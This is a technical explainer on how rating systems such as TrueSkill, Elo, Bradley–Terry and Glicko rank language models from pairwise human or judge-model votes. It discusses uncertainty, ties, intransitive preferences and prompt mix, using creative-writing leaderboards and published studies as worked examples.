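Xbox Live ranked players by μ − 3σ instead of μ. A new player starts at 25 − 3 × 8.33 ≈ 0 and rises as the uncertainty falls. In Microsoft's example, a player with μ = 30 and σ = 5 scores 15, while a friend with μ = 28 and σ = 2 scores 22. The friend ranks higher despite the lower μ because the estimate of the friend's skill is more certain.

Herbrich and colleagues wanted the top of the leaderboard to contain only players who were very likely to be highly skilled. They say a player's skill has a 99% chance of exceeding μ − 3σ. For a normal distribution the chance is about 99.9%, so the score is more cautious than they suggest.

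When τ is above 0, the score can fall after a win. One Xbox player complained to Microsoft about winning a race against three lower-ranked opponents and then dropping about 50 places. The win was so predictable that it barely raised μ, and it reduced σ by less than τ had just increased it. With τ = 0, the score can't fall after a win, because a win always raises μ and lowers σ.

A more basic drawback of using the cautious score to compare language models is that it mixes quality with the number of votes. A new model could write the best stories and still rank below an older one for weeks. That may be acceptable in a game, where players can earn the missing points by playing more, but someone choosing a model wants to know which writes better. Publishing μ and σ separately is clearer. If one model's σ is much larger than the others', the evaluator can collect more votes on it, as *The Hitchhiker's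 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. When every model receives the same number of votes against similar opponents, the σs are nearly equal and the cautious score usually gives the same order as μ.

### Rankings of three or more outputs

In some evaluations, a rater ranks several outputs. TrueSkill can treat the whole ranking as one game with several players. Each output has one performance, and the performances must be in the same order as the ranking.

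TrueSkill compares neighbours in a ranking. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, the calculation uses two conditions: A's performance exceeded B's, and B's exceeded C's. Together they imply that A's exceeded C's, so that pair needs no condition of its own. Adjusting the estimates for A and B affects what the result between B and C implies, and vice versa, so the program alternates between the two pairs until the estimates barely change.

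In an example from Microsoft, eight new players finish with no ties. The winner's μ rises from 25 to 36.8, the last player's falls to 13.2, and σ drops to 5.75 for both. The players in fourth and fifth place end with a lower σ of 4.87 because they have rivals both above and below them, while no result limits how good the winner might be or how weak the last player might be.

Ranking eight stories provides much more information than choosing between two. Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to identify skills from two-player games, but at least 3 from eight-player games. In a writing evaluation, raters would therefore read a quarter as many stories. However, this estimate assumes that both kinds of result are equally reliable. The rules of a game determine who came fifth, but a rater who has just read eight stories may be unsure which was fifth and which was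 sixth.

Evaluators should enter each ranking as a single game. Splitting A > B > C into three separate votes would count one reading of each story as two independent readings, so σ would fall too fast.

### Is the player a model or a text?

TrueSkill's equations don't require a player to be a person. Moser, who explained TrueSkill to programmers on his blog Moserware, suggests using it to choose a holiday destination, with the destinations as players. *SelfGoal* (2024) used TrueSkill to score agents built on language models. In the sentence study, the players were texts.

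What β covers depends on whether the player is a story or a model. A finished story doesn't change between comparisons, so if the story is the player, β only has to cover differences between raters and changes in each rater's mood. If the model is the player, β must also cover variation in quality among its stories. A story's rating estimates how good that story is, while a model's rating estimates how good its next story is likely to be.

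The running example can answer only the second question. Its 300 comparisons give each model 200 votes, but each of the 300 stories appears in just two, whereas each sentence in the sentence study appeared in about 70. With the standard settings, a story's σ would still be above 6 after both votes. Raters also compare only stories written to the same prompt, so no vote connects a lighthouse story with a hospital story, and their ratings would not be on a common scale.

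*Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) treats the items being rated as the players and replaces TrueSkill's normal distribution with a beta distribution. A beta distribution has a lowest and a highest possible value, which suits a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 to 100, so it may be a better choice for rating texts.

Confusing the two kinds of player, stories and models, can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose 50 raters all compare one story by model A with one story by model B, and the evaluator enters their votes as 50 games between the models. Each model's σ will shrink as if it had written 50 stories, but the votes give a precise comparison of only two texts and very little information about the models.

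### An early use on "creative writing"

*RAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied TrueSkill to human votes on what it called creative writing. The paper tested retrieval-augmented thoughts, a method in which a language model drafts an answer step by step and revises each step using text from web searches. It compared this method with four other ways of prompting the same model, GPT-3.5, so TrueSkill rated prompting methods rather than models. More than ten professional annotators voted on pairs of answers without seeing which method had produced them, and the TrueSkill Python package turned the votes into scores.

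| Method | Win rate | μ | σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented thoughts | 81.0% | 29.07 | 1.08 | 25.8 |
| Direct prompt | 46.7% | 24.39 | 1.17 | 20.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 41.7% | 24.31 | 1.09 | 21.0 |
| Search with one result | 38.7% | 23.99 | 1.11 | 20.7 |
| Search with five results | 31.7% | 23.88 | 1.22 | 20.2 |

(The last column follows from the published μ and σ.)

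The annotators clearly preferred the new method. Its 4.7-point lead over the direct prompt implies a win rate of about 78% against it, which fits the new method's overall win rate of 81%.

The scores are too close to rank the other four methods. Their μs span only half a point, less than half of any method's σ, and the cautious score reverses the order of the direct prompt and step-by-step reasoning. The win rates suggest larger differences. The direct prompt won 46.7% of its comparisons and the five-result search won 31.7%, but their μs predict a split of about 53 to 47 between them. Unequal opponents, ties or the order of the votes could have caused this mismatch.

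Wang and colleagues report the lead as a 19.2% improvement (4.68 divided by 24.39). That percentage is meaningless because only differences between ratings matter. If the methods had started at 100 instead of 25, the same votes would have produced the same 4.68-point lead but a 4.7% improvement.

Annotators could also vote that both answers were bad, which counted as a tie. TrueSkill uses a tie only to bring two ratings closer together, so a tie between two terrible answers had the same effect as a tie between two excellent ones.

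The biggest limitation is that the "creative writing" consisted of literature surveys, descriptions such as a life of the novelist Jin Yong, and summaries of historical events such as the American Civil War. Each of these three kinds of task had three subjects, for nine prompts in all. The voting instructions listed relevance, accuracy, completeness, readability and, for plans in the video game Minecraft, whether a player could carry them out. A method that looks up facts has an obvious advantage on such tasks. The result is good evidence that searching the web improved GPT-3.5's factual writing, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the method would help a model write a better story.

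## Does the choice of rating system change the ranking?

If raters compare every pair of models about equally often, the choice of rating system hardly changes the ranking. When they compare some pairs far more often than others, two sound systems can rank the models differently from the same votes. Elo's K-factor and the treatment of ties can affect the ranking as much as the choice among Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill.

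### Balanced comparisons give nearly the same order

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) applied Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain to two sets of human votes. Glicko, a 1995 extension of Elo, stores an uncertainty for each player, as TrueSkill does, and adjusts ratings faster when they are more uncertain. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's comparisons at random and usually moves to the winner. A model's score is the share of walkers that end up on it.

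The smaller dataset, SLAM, has 2,858 comparisons between 11 models, each of which took part in 501 to 529 of them. On these comparisons, the rankings from Bradley–Terry, Glicko, the Markov chain and plain win share correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99. Elo's ranking agreed slightly less with the others, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) explains this agreement by proving that Bradley–Terry ranks models in the same order as their win shares when every pair is equally likely to meet. A Bradley–Terry fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When all models face the same opponents equally often, a model with a higher rating has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. In the running example, the win shares alone put A, B and C in the right order, and Bradley–Terry adds only the size of the gaps.

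Elo's weaker agreement comes at least partly from the order of the votes. In 2023, Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging Elo scores over at least 100 shuffled orders. Daynauth and colleagues object that shuffling isn't enough, because two runs of 10,000 shuffles each, with K = 25, ranked the same two models in opposite orders, more than ten points apart each time. That gap is surprisingly large, since a true average of 10,000 independent shuffles should have a random error of only about half a point. The reversal may therefore be due more to how the runs combined their results than to Elo.

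### Uneven comparisons make the systems disagree

The larger dataset came from Chatbot Arena and had 244,978 comparisons between 57 models. One model took part in only 954 comparisons and another in 30,416. On this dataset, correlations between the rating systems' rankings fell as low as 0.74, although the correlation between Elo and Bradley–Terry was still 0.94.

To compare the rating systems, Daynauth and colleagues looked for triples in which one model beat a second in most comparisons and the second beat a third, and checked whether each system's ranking kept that order. They also fitted each system to 75% of the votes and used it to predict the rest.

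| System | Triples kept, Arena | Triples kept, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A random order would keep about one triple in six. The SLAM percentages are all consistent with a total of 120 triples. If that is the total, Bradley–Terry kept 68 and the Markov chain kept 62, a difference too small to favour any system. Each pair of SLAM models was compared only about 52 times, so many of the majorities behind those triples were probably due to chance.

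On the Arena votes, Bradley–Terry was best at keeping triples in order but third at prediction. The triples test only the order of the models, while the prediction score also depends on the gaps between their ratings, so a system can rank every model correctly and still overestimate how often the better model in a pair wins.

The prediction score, F1, compares the number of wins a system predicted for each pair with the number that occurred. It in effect equals twice the smaller number divided by the sum of the two. If a system predicts 60 wins and 50 occur, it scores 2 × 50/110 = 0.91. If two equal models each win 50 of 100 comparisons, a system that predicts 50 scores a perfect 1, even though it could do no better than a coin flip on any single vote. So Elo's 0.90 doesn't mean that it predicted 90% of the votes correctly.

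Uneven pairing can distort a ranking more than these figures suggest. Tang, Wang and Jin constructed an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, in which player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 loses 99% of games against player 1 and wins 70% against player 4. Even with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry gives player 3 a θ of 4.60 and player 2 a θ of 0.89. That puts player 3 about 640 Elo points ahead, with a predicted 98% of wins between them. With 10,000 simulated games, the two players' uncertainty intervals were far apart, so the usual error bars did not reveal the mistake.

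This schedule is extreme, and the error required both uneven pairing and win rates that no single set of Bradley–Terry ratings can reproduce. If the Bradley–Terry model fit exactly, any schedule that linked all the players would give the correct order with enough data. But real evaluators can't count on an exact fit, and the Arena's pairing was uneven in a similar way, since strong models tended to meet other strong models. A writing evaluation in which every model answers every prompt can avoid the problem by comparing every pair of models equally often.

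### Why Elo came first in one study and last in another

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Elo, Bradley–Terry, TrueSkill and Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko that also tracks how erratic each player is. The tests used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chats, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web and 30,000 on questions about images. Each system went through the votes in chronological order, predicting a win, loss or tie for each before updating its ratings.

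On the search votes, Elo predicted 43.9% of results correctly and the other three systems between 46.3% and 47.0%. On the image votes, Elo was right 42.8% of the time and the others 46.9% to 47.2%. These figures look low because there were three possible results. Always predicting a tie would have been right 30% to 40% of the time.

Daynauth and colleagues had found Elo the best predictor on Arena votes. The results conflict partly because one study scored win totals and the other scored individual votes, with ties as a separate result. The studies also used different versions of Bradley–Terry. Daynauth and colleagues fitted it to all the training votes at once, whereas Tang, Zhang and colleagues used an online version that updates after each vote.

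The online version of Bradley–Terry uses Elo's update in different units, but it has its own step size in place of K and treats ties differently. It counts a tie as both a win and a loss, which moves the ratings twice as far as Elo's half-win does for the same step size. If the step sizes matched and ties were treated the same way, the two systems would make identical predictions. Elo's deficit against this version must therefore come from those settings and can't show that Bradley–Terry is a better model of the votes.

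Daynauth and colleagues, by contrast, tried 100 values of K and found that the best was below the customary 32. They also found that Elo's predictions depended heavily on K, which is a good reason not to trust an Elo leaderboard with an untested K.

Tang, Wang and Jin make a fairer comparison, because they tuned every system and let Elo's step size shrink as votes accumulated. They measured log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and equals 0.693 when every prediction is 50%. On 1.49 million Arena votes, Glicko scored 0.6602, Elo 0.6607 and TrueSkill 0.6611. These differences are too small to matter when choosing a system. A method that used no ratings, only how often each model had beaten each opponent, scored 0.6619.

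Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets because they found that Bradley–Terry overrated strong models. GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, had a prediction score of 0.82 under Bradley–Terry and 0.95 under Elo. They attribute this to Bradley–Terry working poorly when a model rarely loses. But a full Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's win total on the votes it was fitted to, so it shouldn't systematically overstate wins on similar votes. Ties might explain the discrepancy, because GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of its decisive comparisons, and a system that applied this rate to all comparisons, including ties, would predict too many wins. The scores are therefore weaker evidence for Glicko than they appear.

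### Three ways to handle a tie

The simplest method counts a tie as half a win for each model. Chatbot Arena did this in its Bradley–Terry fit, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does the same by splitting each tie into a win and a loss, each with half the usual weight. Another method drops ties. The TrueSkill program in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) updates ratings only after decisive results. A third method estimates the probability of a tie along with the ratings.

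In the running example, raters had to pick a winner, and A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 comparisons the rater saw no difference and guessed, with 15 guesses going each way. If raters had been able to vote for a tie, A would have had 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a 60% share and a 70-point lead, as before. Dropping them gives A 64% of the decisive votes and a 102-point lead. On average, then, forcing a choice gives the same result as counting ties as half-wins, but the guesses add some noise.

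If all pairs tie equally often, this mostly stretches or shrinks the scale. The order can change when some models tie much more than others. Suppose models X and Y each meet the same opponent 100 times:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Lead with ties as half-wins | Lead with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 52 | 30 | 18 | 78 | 96 |
| Model Y | 30 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 191 |

X is slightly ahead when ties count as half-wins, but Y leads by 95 points without the ties. The right order depends on what raters meant by a tie. If they thought the two stories were equally good, Y's 60 ties are evidence that it is close to its opponent in quality. If they hadn't read carefully, the 40 decisive votes may be a better guide.

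Statisticians have proposed two standard ways to model ties within Bradley–Terry. In the 1967 version by Rao and Kupper, a model wins only if it is ahead by more than a threshold, much like TrueSkill's draw margin. In Davidson's version from 1970, wins for i, wins for j and ties occur in the proportions

e^θ_i : e^θ_j : ν√(e^θ_i × e^θ_j)

A larger ν means more ties. For a fixed ν, ties become rarer as the ratings move apart, but only slowly at first. If equally rated models tie 30% of the time, models 100 points apart should tie 29% of the time under Davidson's version and 28% under Rao and Kupper's. At 400 points apart, they should tie 20% and 11% of the time, respectively.

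Both versions assume that any two pairs of models with the same rating gap tie equally often. Ameli and colleagues found that this assumption fitted 1.37 million Arena votes poorly. About 20% of the votes were ties, and the standard versions had errors above 10% when fitted to them. Their *factored tie model* gives each pair its own threshold, the sum of a contribution from each model. This reduced the errors on ties by a factor of about 100 and improved the fit to wins and losses.

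Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the version that Ameli and colleagues used for their main ranking has 20 tie parameters for each of 129 chatbots, or 2,580 in all, to describe ties among 3,455 pairs. A small writing evaluation would have too little data to estimate so many parameters. The better fit also changed the ranking very little. The highest-ranked chatbots stayed in similar positions across variants of the statistical model, and the differences lower down depended more on whether the variant allowed the chatbots' performances to be correlated than on how it handled ties.

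### A tie often reflects the prompt

Counting a tie as half a win moves the two models' ratings closer together, which makes sense if ties show that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by leaving the ratings unchanged after every tie. They still required the rating systems to predict ties, so skipping the updates didn't make the test easier.

Prediction improved for all four systems, by a relative 3.0% on average for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small. Elo rose from 42.8% to 45.1% on the image votes, and TrueSkill from 46.86% to 46.90% on the search votes. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains did not come simply from making fewer updates. Predictions of both wins and ties improved.

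To find out what ties reflect, Tang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, a user has little reason to prefer either one, even if one is much better at other tasks.

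By comparison, how close two ratings were barely predicted ties. Ties were rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating gaps. This is weaker evidence against the standard tie models than it seems, because they also predict little change in the tie rate until the gap is large. The improvement from ignoring ties is stronger evidence that counting them as half-wins is misleading.

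How ties are treated may matter less for stories than for factual questions, because the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties than average. A tie between two stories may well mean that the rater thought them equally good or equally bad, since there is no single correct answer that both could contain. An evaluator should therefore fit the ratings twice, once with ties counted as half-wins and once without ties. If the order changes, the votes don't support a firm ranking of the models that moved.

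### Two extreme scores on a story leaderboard

Lech Mazur's creative writing leaderboard published two sets of ratings in April 2026. Models write short stories around ten required elements, and judge models compare the stories. The main rating uses a Thurstone-style method based on how much better the winning story was, and a Bradley–Terry rating serves as a check. Baidu's ERNIE 5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had main ratings of −1.33 and −1.42, which placed them 17th and 18th of 23. Under Bradley–Terry, both scored −14.98 and tied for last.

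The most likely cause is that neither model had won a comparison, so Bradley–Terry could not give either one a finite rating. Their scores are identical to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely for two fitted estimates but is easy to explain if the program gave both models the same very low substitute score. The Thurstone-style method can still give a model with no wins a moderate score if it lost narrowly or faced strong opponents.

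The two models had probably also received few comparisons. Only 134 of the 253 possible pairs had been compared directly, and these models had the widest uncertainty intervals on the leaderboard, more than three times the typical width. The Bradley–Terry scores imply that Grok 4.20, which the main method ranks last, would be favored over ERNIE 5 by about 28,000 to 1. The two models' moderate ratings are more believable than −14.98, but neither rating places them precisely.

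The two methods largely agree on the order of the other 21 models, with a correlation of 0.99. A few neighbouring models swap places. For example, GPT-5.2 is half a point ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main rating but 1.2 points behind under Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry ignores margins, which might explain this as easily as the choice of rating model.

The Bradley–Terry ratings average zero, so the two extreme scores also raise the average of the other 21 to 1.43. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* warns that the main ratings also depend on which models are in the pool. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks models by having them debate exam questions, chose TrueSkill after seeing a similar shift, in which adding one model raised DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score from 1963 to 1981. That rise alone doesn't show that the ratings are unstable, since only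 the gaps between models matter.

The remedy for ERNIE 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast is to compare them with weaker models. If they are as good as the main rating suggests, they should soon win a comparison, and Bradley–Terry could then give them meaningful scores.

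## What must be true of the votes for one score to make sense?

Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill all place each model on a single scale of quality. The scores mean what they appear to mean only if four assumptions hold:

- Raters share one scale of quality, so their disagreements come from chance and not from lasting differences in taste.
- Preferences have *transitivity*: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The gaps between models must also add up.
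- Chance plays an equally large part for every pair of models and every prompt.
- The mix of prompts stays the same.

These are strong restrictions. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate, but a Bradley–Terry model describes all 190 rates with only 19 free parameters. Fang and colleagues count this loss of flexibility among the main limitations of Bradley–Terry.

### Votes that go in a circle

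Suppose three equally large groups of raters judge models A, B and C. One group cares most about plot and ranks the models A-B-C, from best to worst. Another cares most about characters and ranks them B-C-A, and the third cares most about style and ranks them C-A-B.

| Pair | Plot group | Character group | Style group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B and C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
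| C and A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

Every rater here is consistent, yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles are called Condorcet cycles, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described them in 1785.

If raters compare each pair equally often, every model wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair. All three predictions are wrong, and more votes won't correct them. The equal ratings are fair in that no model has a better claim to first place, but three models that nobody could tell apart would get the same ratings.

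Leaving out a pair makes the scores more misleading. If the evaluator never compares C with A, the fit puts A about 120 points above B and B about 120 above C, so A leads C by about 241 points, even though raters would prefer C to A by 2 to 1.

Cycles arise easily when several criteria compete. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, though it searched many combinations of measures and models and needed only one cycle per subject. Cycles also become more likely as the number of candidates grows. If three raters rank outputs at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 with three outputs and at least 44% with 30, according to the lower bound in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*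 (2025). Cycles are rarer than this among real readers because they share some tastes.

### A consistent order is not enough

Ratings can put models in the wrong order even when the votes contain no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) demonstrates this with three players, one of whom narrowly beats the other two.

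In creative writing, model A might write experimental stories that 55% of raters prefer to anything else and 45% like least. B and C write conventional stories, and 90% of raters prefer B's to C's. With 100 comparisons per pair, A beats B and C 55 times each, and B beats C 90 times. A beats both rivals but has only 110 wins in total, compared with B's 135. The fitted ratings put B about 63 points above A and predict that B will win 59% of its comparisons with A, but it won only 45%.

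The fit fails because it requires gaps to add up. A's small lead over B and B's huge lead over C should give A an even bigger lead over C, but A doesn't have one. An evaluator can test for this by converting each win rate into points and adding the gaps from A to B to C and back to A, which should total zero. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) uses this condition to separate the part of the votes that one score per model can express from the cyclic remainder.

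| Votes | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 70 | 70 | −147 | about −6 |
| Three groups in a cycle | 120 | 120 | 120 | 361 |
| Experimental stories | 35 | 382 | −35 | 382 |

With 100 votes per pair, random error in the total is around 60 points, so the running example passes the test easily. The experimental stories fail as badly as the cycle does, even though their majorities form a consistent order.

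Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, its consistency. The predicted log-odds of a win are then the gap in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. A model with low consistency is predicted to stay close to 50–50 against everyone, so the experimental writer could be rated strongest without having to win by large margins. But two numbers are harder to interpret than one, especially when the fit is cyclic and gives no ranking.

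### How often do real votes break transitivity?

Judge models regularly break transitivity on single prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two judge models compare outputs from trios of language models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, which is close to chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would be non-transitive 25% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured non-transitivity on long answers to questions and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

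These cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. When the judge saw every pair in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle overall. When it saw each pair in a single random order, a few trios did. The gaps between models still didn't add up exactly, and ranking the models by their win rates against one fixed opponent gave different results depending on the opponent.

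Chance alone can produce a cycle, so the raw count overstates the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies in language models' choices, including choices about moral dilemmas, and found that it could not for any combination of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the violations are real, but we can't infer from it how much they would disturb a ranking of stories, because comparing stories is a different kind of choice.

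The evidence on human votes is less direct. Tang, Wang and Jin tested a method on Arena votes that keeps a separate record for each pair of chatbots instead of rating each chatbot. These records can represent cycles, so strong cycles should have given the method an advantage over Elo, but it predicted slightly worse. The test could have missed weak cycles, because a single pair's record is noisy. In games between people, Bertrand and colleagues found that chess was fully transitive among pairs of strong players who had played each other more than 80 times, while the video game StarCraft II was less transitive. Fiction may well be less transitive than chess, because readers can disagree about what makes one story better than another.

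### What a 50–50 split can mean

Suppose raters split evenly between a story by A and a story by B. They may all be wavering, half may firmly prefer A's story and half B's, or they may have no preference and be guessing because the form makes them choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases.

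Researchers can separate them by asking some raters about the same pair twice and by letting raters say that they have no preference.

| Cause of the even split | Two different raters disagree | One rater changes their vote | Raters with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The same method works on an uneven split. When A beats B in 60% of comparisons, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If raters also contradict themselves 48% of the time, the split is all noise, and if they never do, it is all taste. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, the difference between the two rates directly measures lasting disagreement. They checked this only on simulated votes, and their proof assumes that a rater's second vote is independent of the first. A rater who remembers the first vote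 may repeat it to seem consistent, and noise would then be counted as taste.

Anonymous votes don't reveal the camps even when an evaluator looks at many pairs instead of one. Suppose half the raters rank three models A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible orders are equally common, so the two populations produce identical votes. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of raters in the second.

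*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that, in data used to train language models, pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify hidden groups of people with different preferences. Rankings of three outputs can supply the missing information. *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (MIT News) describes a related proof that pairwise comparisons reveal nothing about correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like A also tend to like B. Three-way rankings from large numbers of people do reveal these correlations.

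A writing evaluation can easily get much of this information by recording who cast each vote. If one rater compares A with B, B with C and A with C, the three votes amount to a ranking. The Arena data analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times, so nobody can reconstruct such rankings from the data.

### The mix of prompts decides the winner

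Even if all raters have the same tastes, a single score can be misleading when models are good at different kinds of writing. Suppose model A wins 70% of its comparisons with model B on poems and 40% on letters. If a share p of the prompts ask for poems and the rest ask for letters, A's overall win rate is 0.4 + 0.3p. A therefore wins more than half of the comparisons only if more than a third of the prompts ask for poems.

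| Share of poems | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | −49 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 90% | 67% | 123 |

An evaluator who writes 50 poem prompts and 50 letter prompts will rank A first, and one who writes 20 poem prompts and 80 letter prompts will rank B first. Each ranking is correct for its own prompts. More votes on the same mix make the lead more certain but no more relevant to someone who only writes letters.

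In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a Google DeepMind study, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how easily the mix of prompts could change an Elo ranking. They used 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first. They then added copies of prompts on which it had done badly. By the time they had added 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, although no model's output had changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that rates itself first may be biased, but the effect of the copies doesn't depend on which model deserved to be first.

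They also simulated developers repeatedly releasing whichever model would score highest. Under Elo, the new models specialised in the skill that was most common among the prompts. A creative writing leaderboard made up mostly of fantasy prompts could likewise reward developers for neglecting other kinds of writing.

### Points measure noise as well as quality

A rating gap reflects both the difference in quality and the random noise in each vote. Ameli and colleagues point out that multiplying all the skills and all the noise in a Thurstone model by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The votes can therefore measure a difference in quality only relative to the noise.

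Suppose a panel of careful raters prefers A to B 60% of the time, which puts A 70 points ahead. If a second panel reads the same stories and sees the same average difference in quality, but its votes are twice as noisy, A wins only 55% of the time and leads by 35 points. If its votes were instead half as noisy as the first panel's, A would win 69% of the time and lead by about 142 points. A 70-point gap on one leaderboard may therefore reflect a larger difference in quality than a 140-point gap on another, if the first leaderboard used noisier raters.

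Within one leaderboard, differences in noise between pairs distort the scores. Two models that resemble each other may do well and badly on the same prompts, so part of the luck cancels when a rater compares them. If their performances have a correlation of 0.75, the noise in the difference is half what it would be with no correlation, and a 60% win rate becomes 69%. In a standard fit, the extra wins appear as a larger difference in skill. If comparisons of A with C in the running example were twice as noisy as the others, A would beat C only about 60% of the time, and the fit would shrink all the skill gaps, including those for pairs with normal noise.

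### Alternatives from game theory and voting theory

Liu and colleagues replace the average over prompts with a game between three players. The "king" picks a model, the "rebel" picks a challenger, and the third player picks a prompt. The king wants its model's answer to win, the rebel mostly wants the opposite, and the prompt player wants a prompt on which the two answers differ clearly in quality. The method looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices (usually partly random) in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by always picking that model while the others kept to the equilibrium.

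A copy of a prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so it shouldn't affect the result. But games can have many equilibria, and a standard way of choosing between them gave results that changed when prompts were copied, so Liu and colleagues designed a method that detects duplicates. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after they added 500 copies.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why a prompt is common. If an evaluator pasted in the same letter prompt 50 times by mistake, the extra copies should add no weight. But if half of all users want letters, ignoring the repetition discards important information about what users want. Liu and colleagues recognise that ignoring repeated votes conflicts with the spirit of voting theory, in which 50 people who agree should get 50 times the weight of one.

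Game theory can also handle cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a training method that looks for a mixture of outputs that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three groups of raters above, that mixture uses A, B and C a third of the time each. This avoids declaring a false winner, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose one model.

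Voting theory starts from the differences in users' tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models a-b-c-d-e-f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top, and these are the three models the minority likes least. The proposed remedy is *local stability*. A top k is locally stable if no excluded model is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of users. Here 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is over the limit of one third, so the top three is not locally stable.

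Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated population based on Arena votes, with 20 models and a cluster of users for each of 20 prompt categories. When users within a cluster had similar tastes, Bradley–Terry's top four and top five both failed the test, while the two new ranking methods passed at every list length. But the simulation assumed that users cluster by category and never contradict themselves. The new methods also have to choose each user's comparisons as they go, so they can't rerank votes already collected. A high rank means something different under these methods, because a model can reach it by being a large minority's favourite, even if most users would choose a lower-ranked model.

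More flexible statistical models are also harder to fit. The logarithm of Bradley–Terry's likelihood is concave, so an algorithm that improves the fit step by step can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with this property can represent cyclic preferences. A model that allows for cycles therefore lacks this guarantee, and it usually has more parameters to estimate from the same votes.

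### Why one score can still be useful

A Bradley–Terry rating can be a good summary even when its assumptions are false. When every pair of models is compared equally often, the rating puts models in the same order as their win shares, meaning how often raters preferred each model to the others on these prompts. Win shares describe those preferences correctly whether or not a single scale of quality exists.

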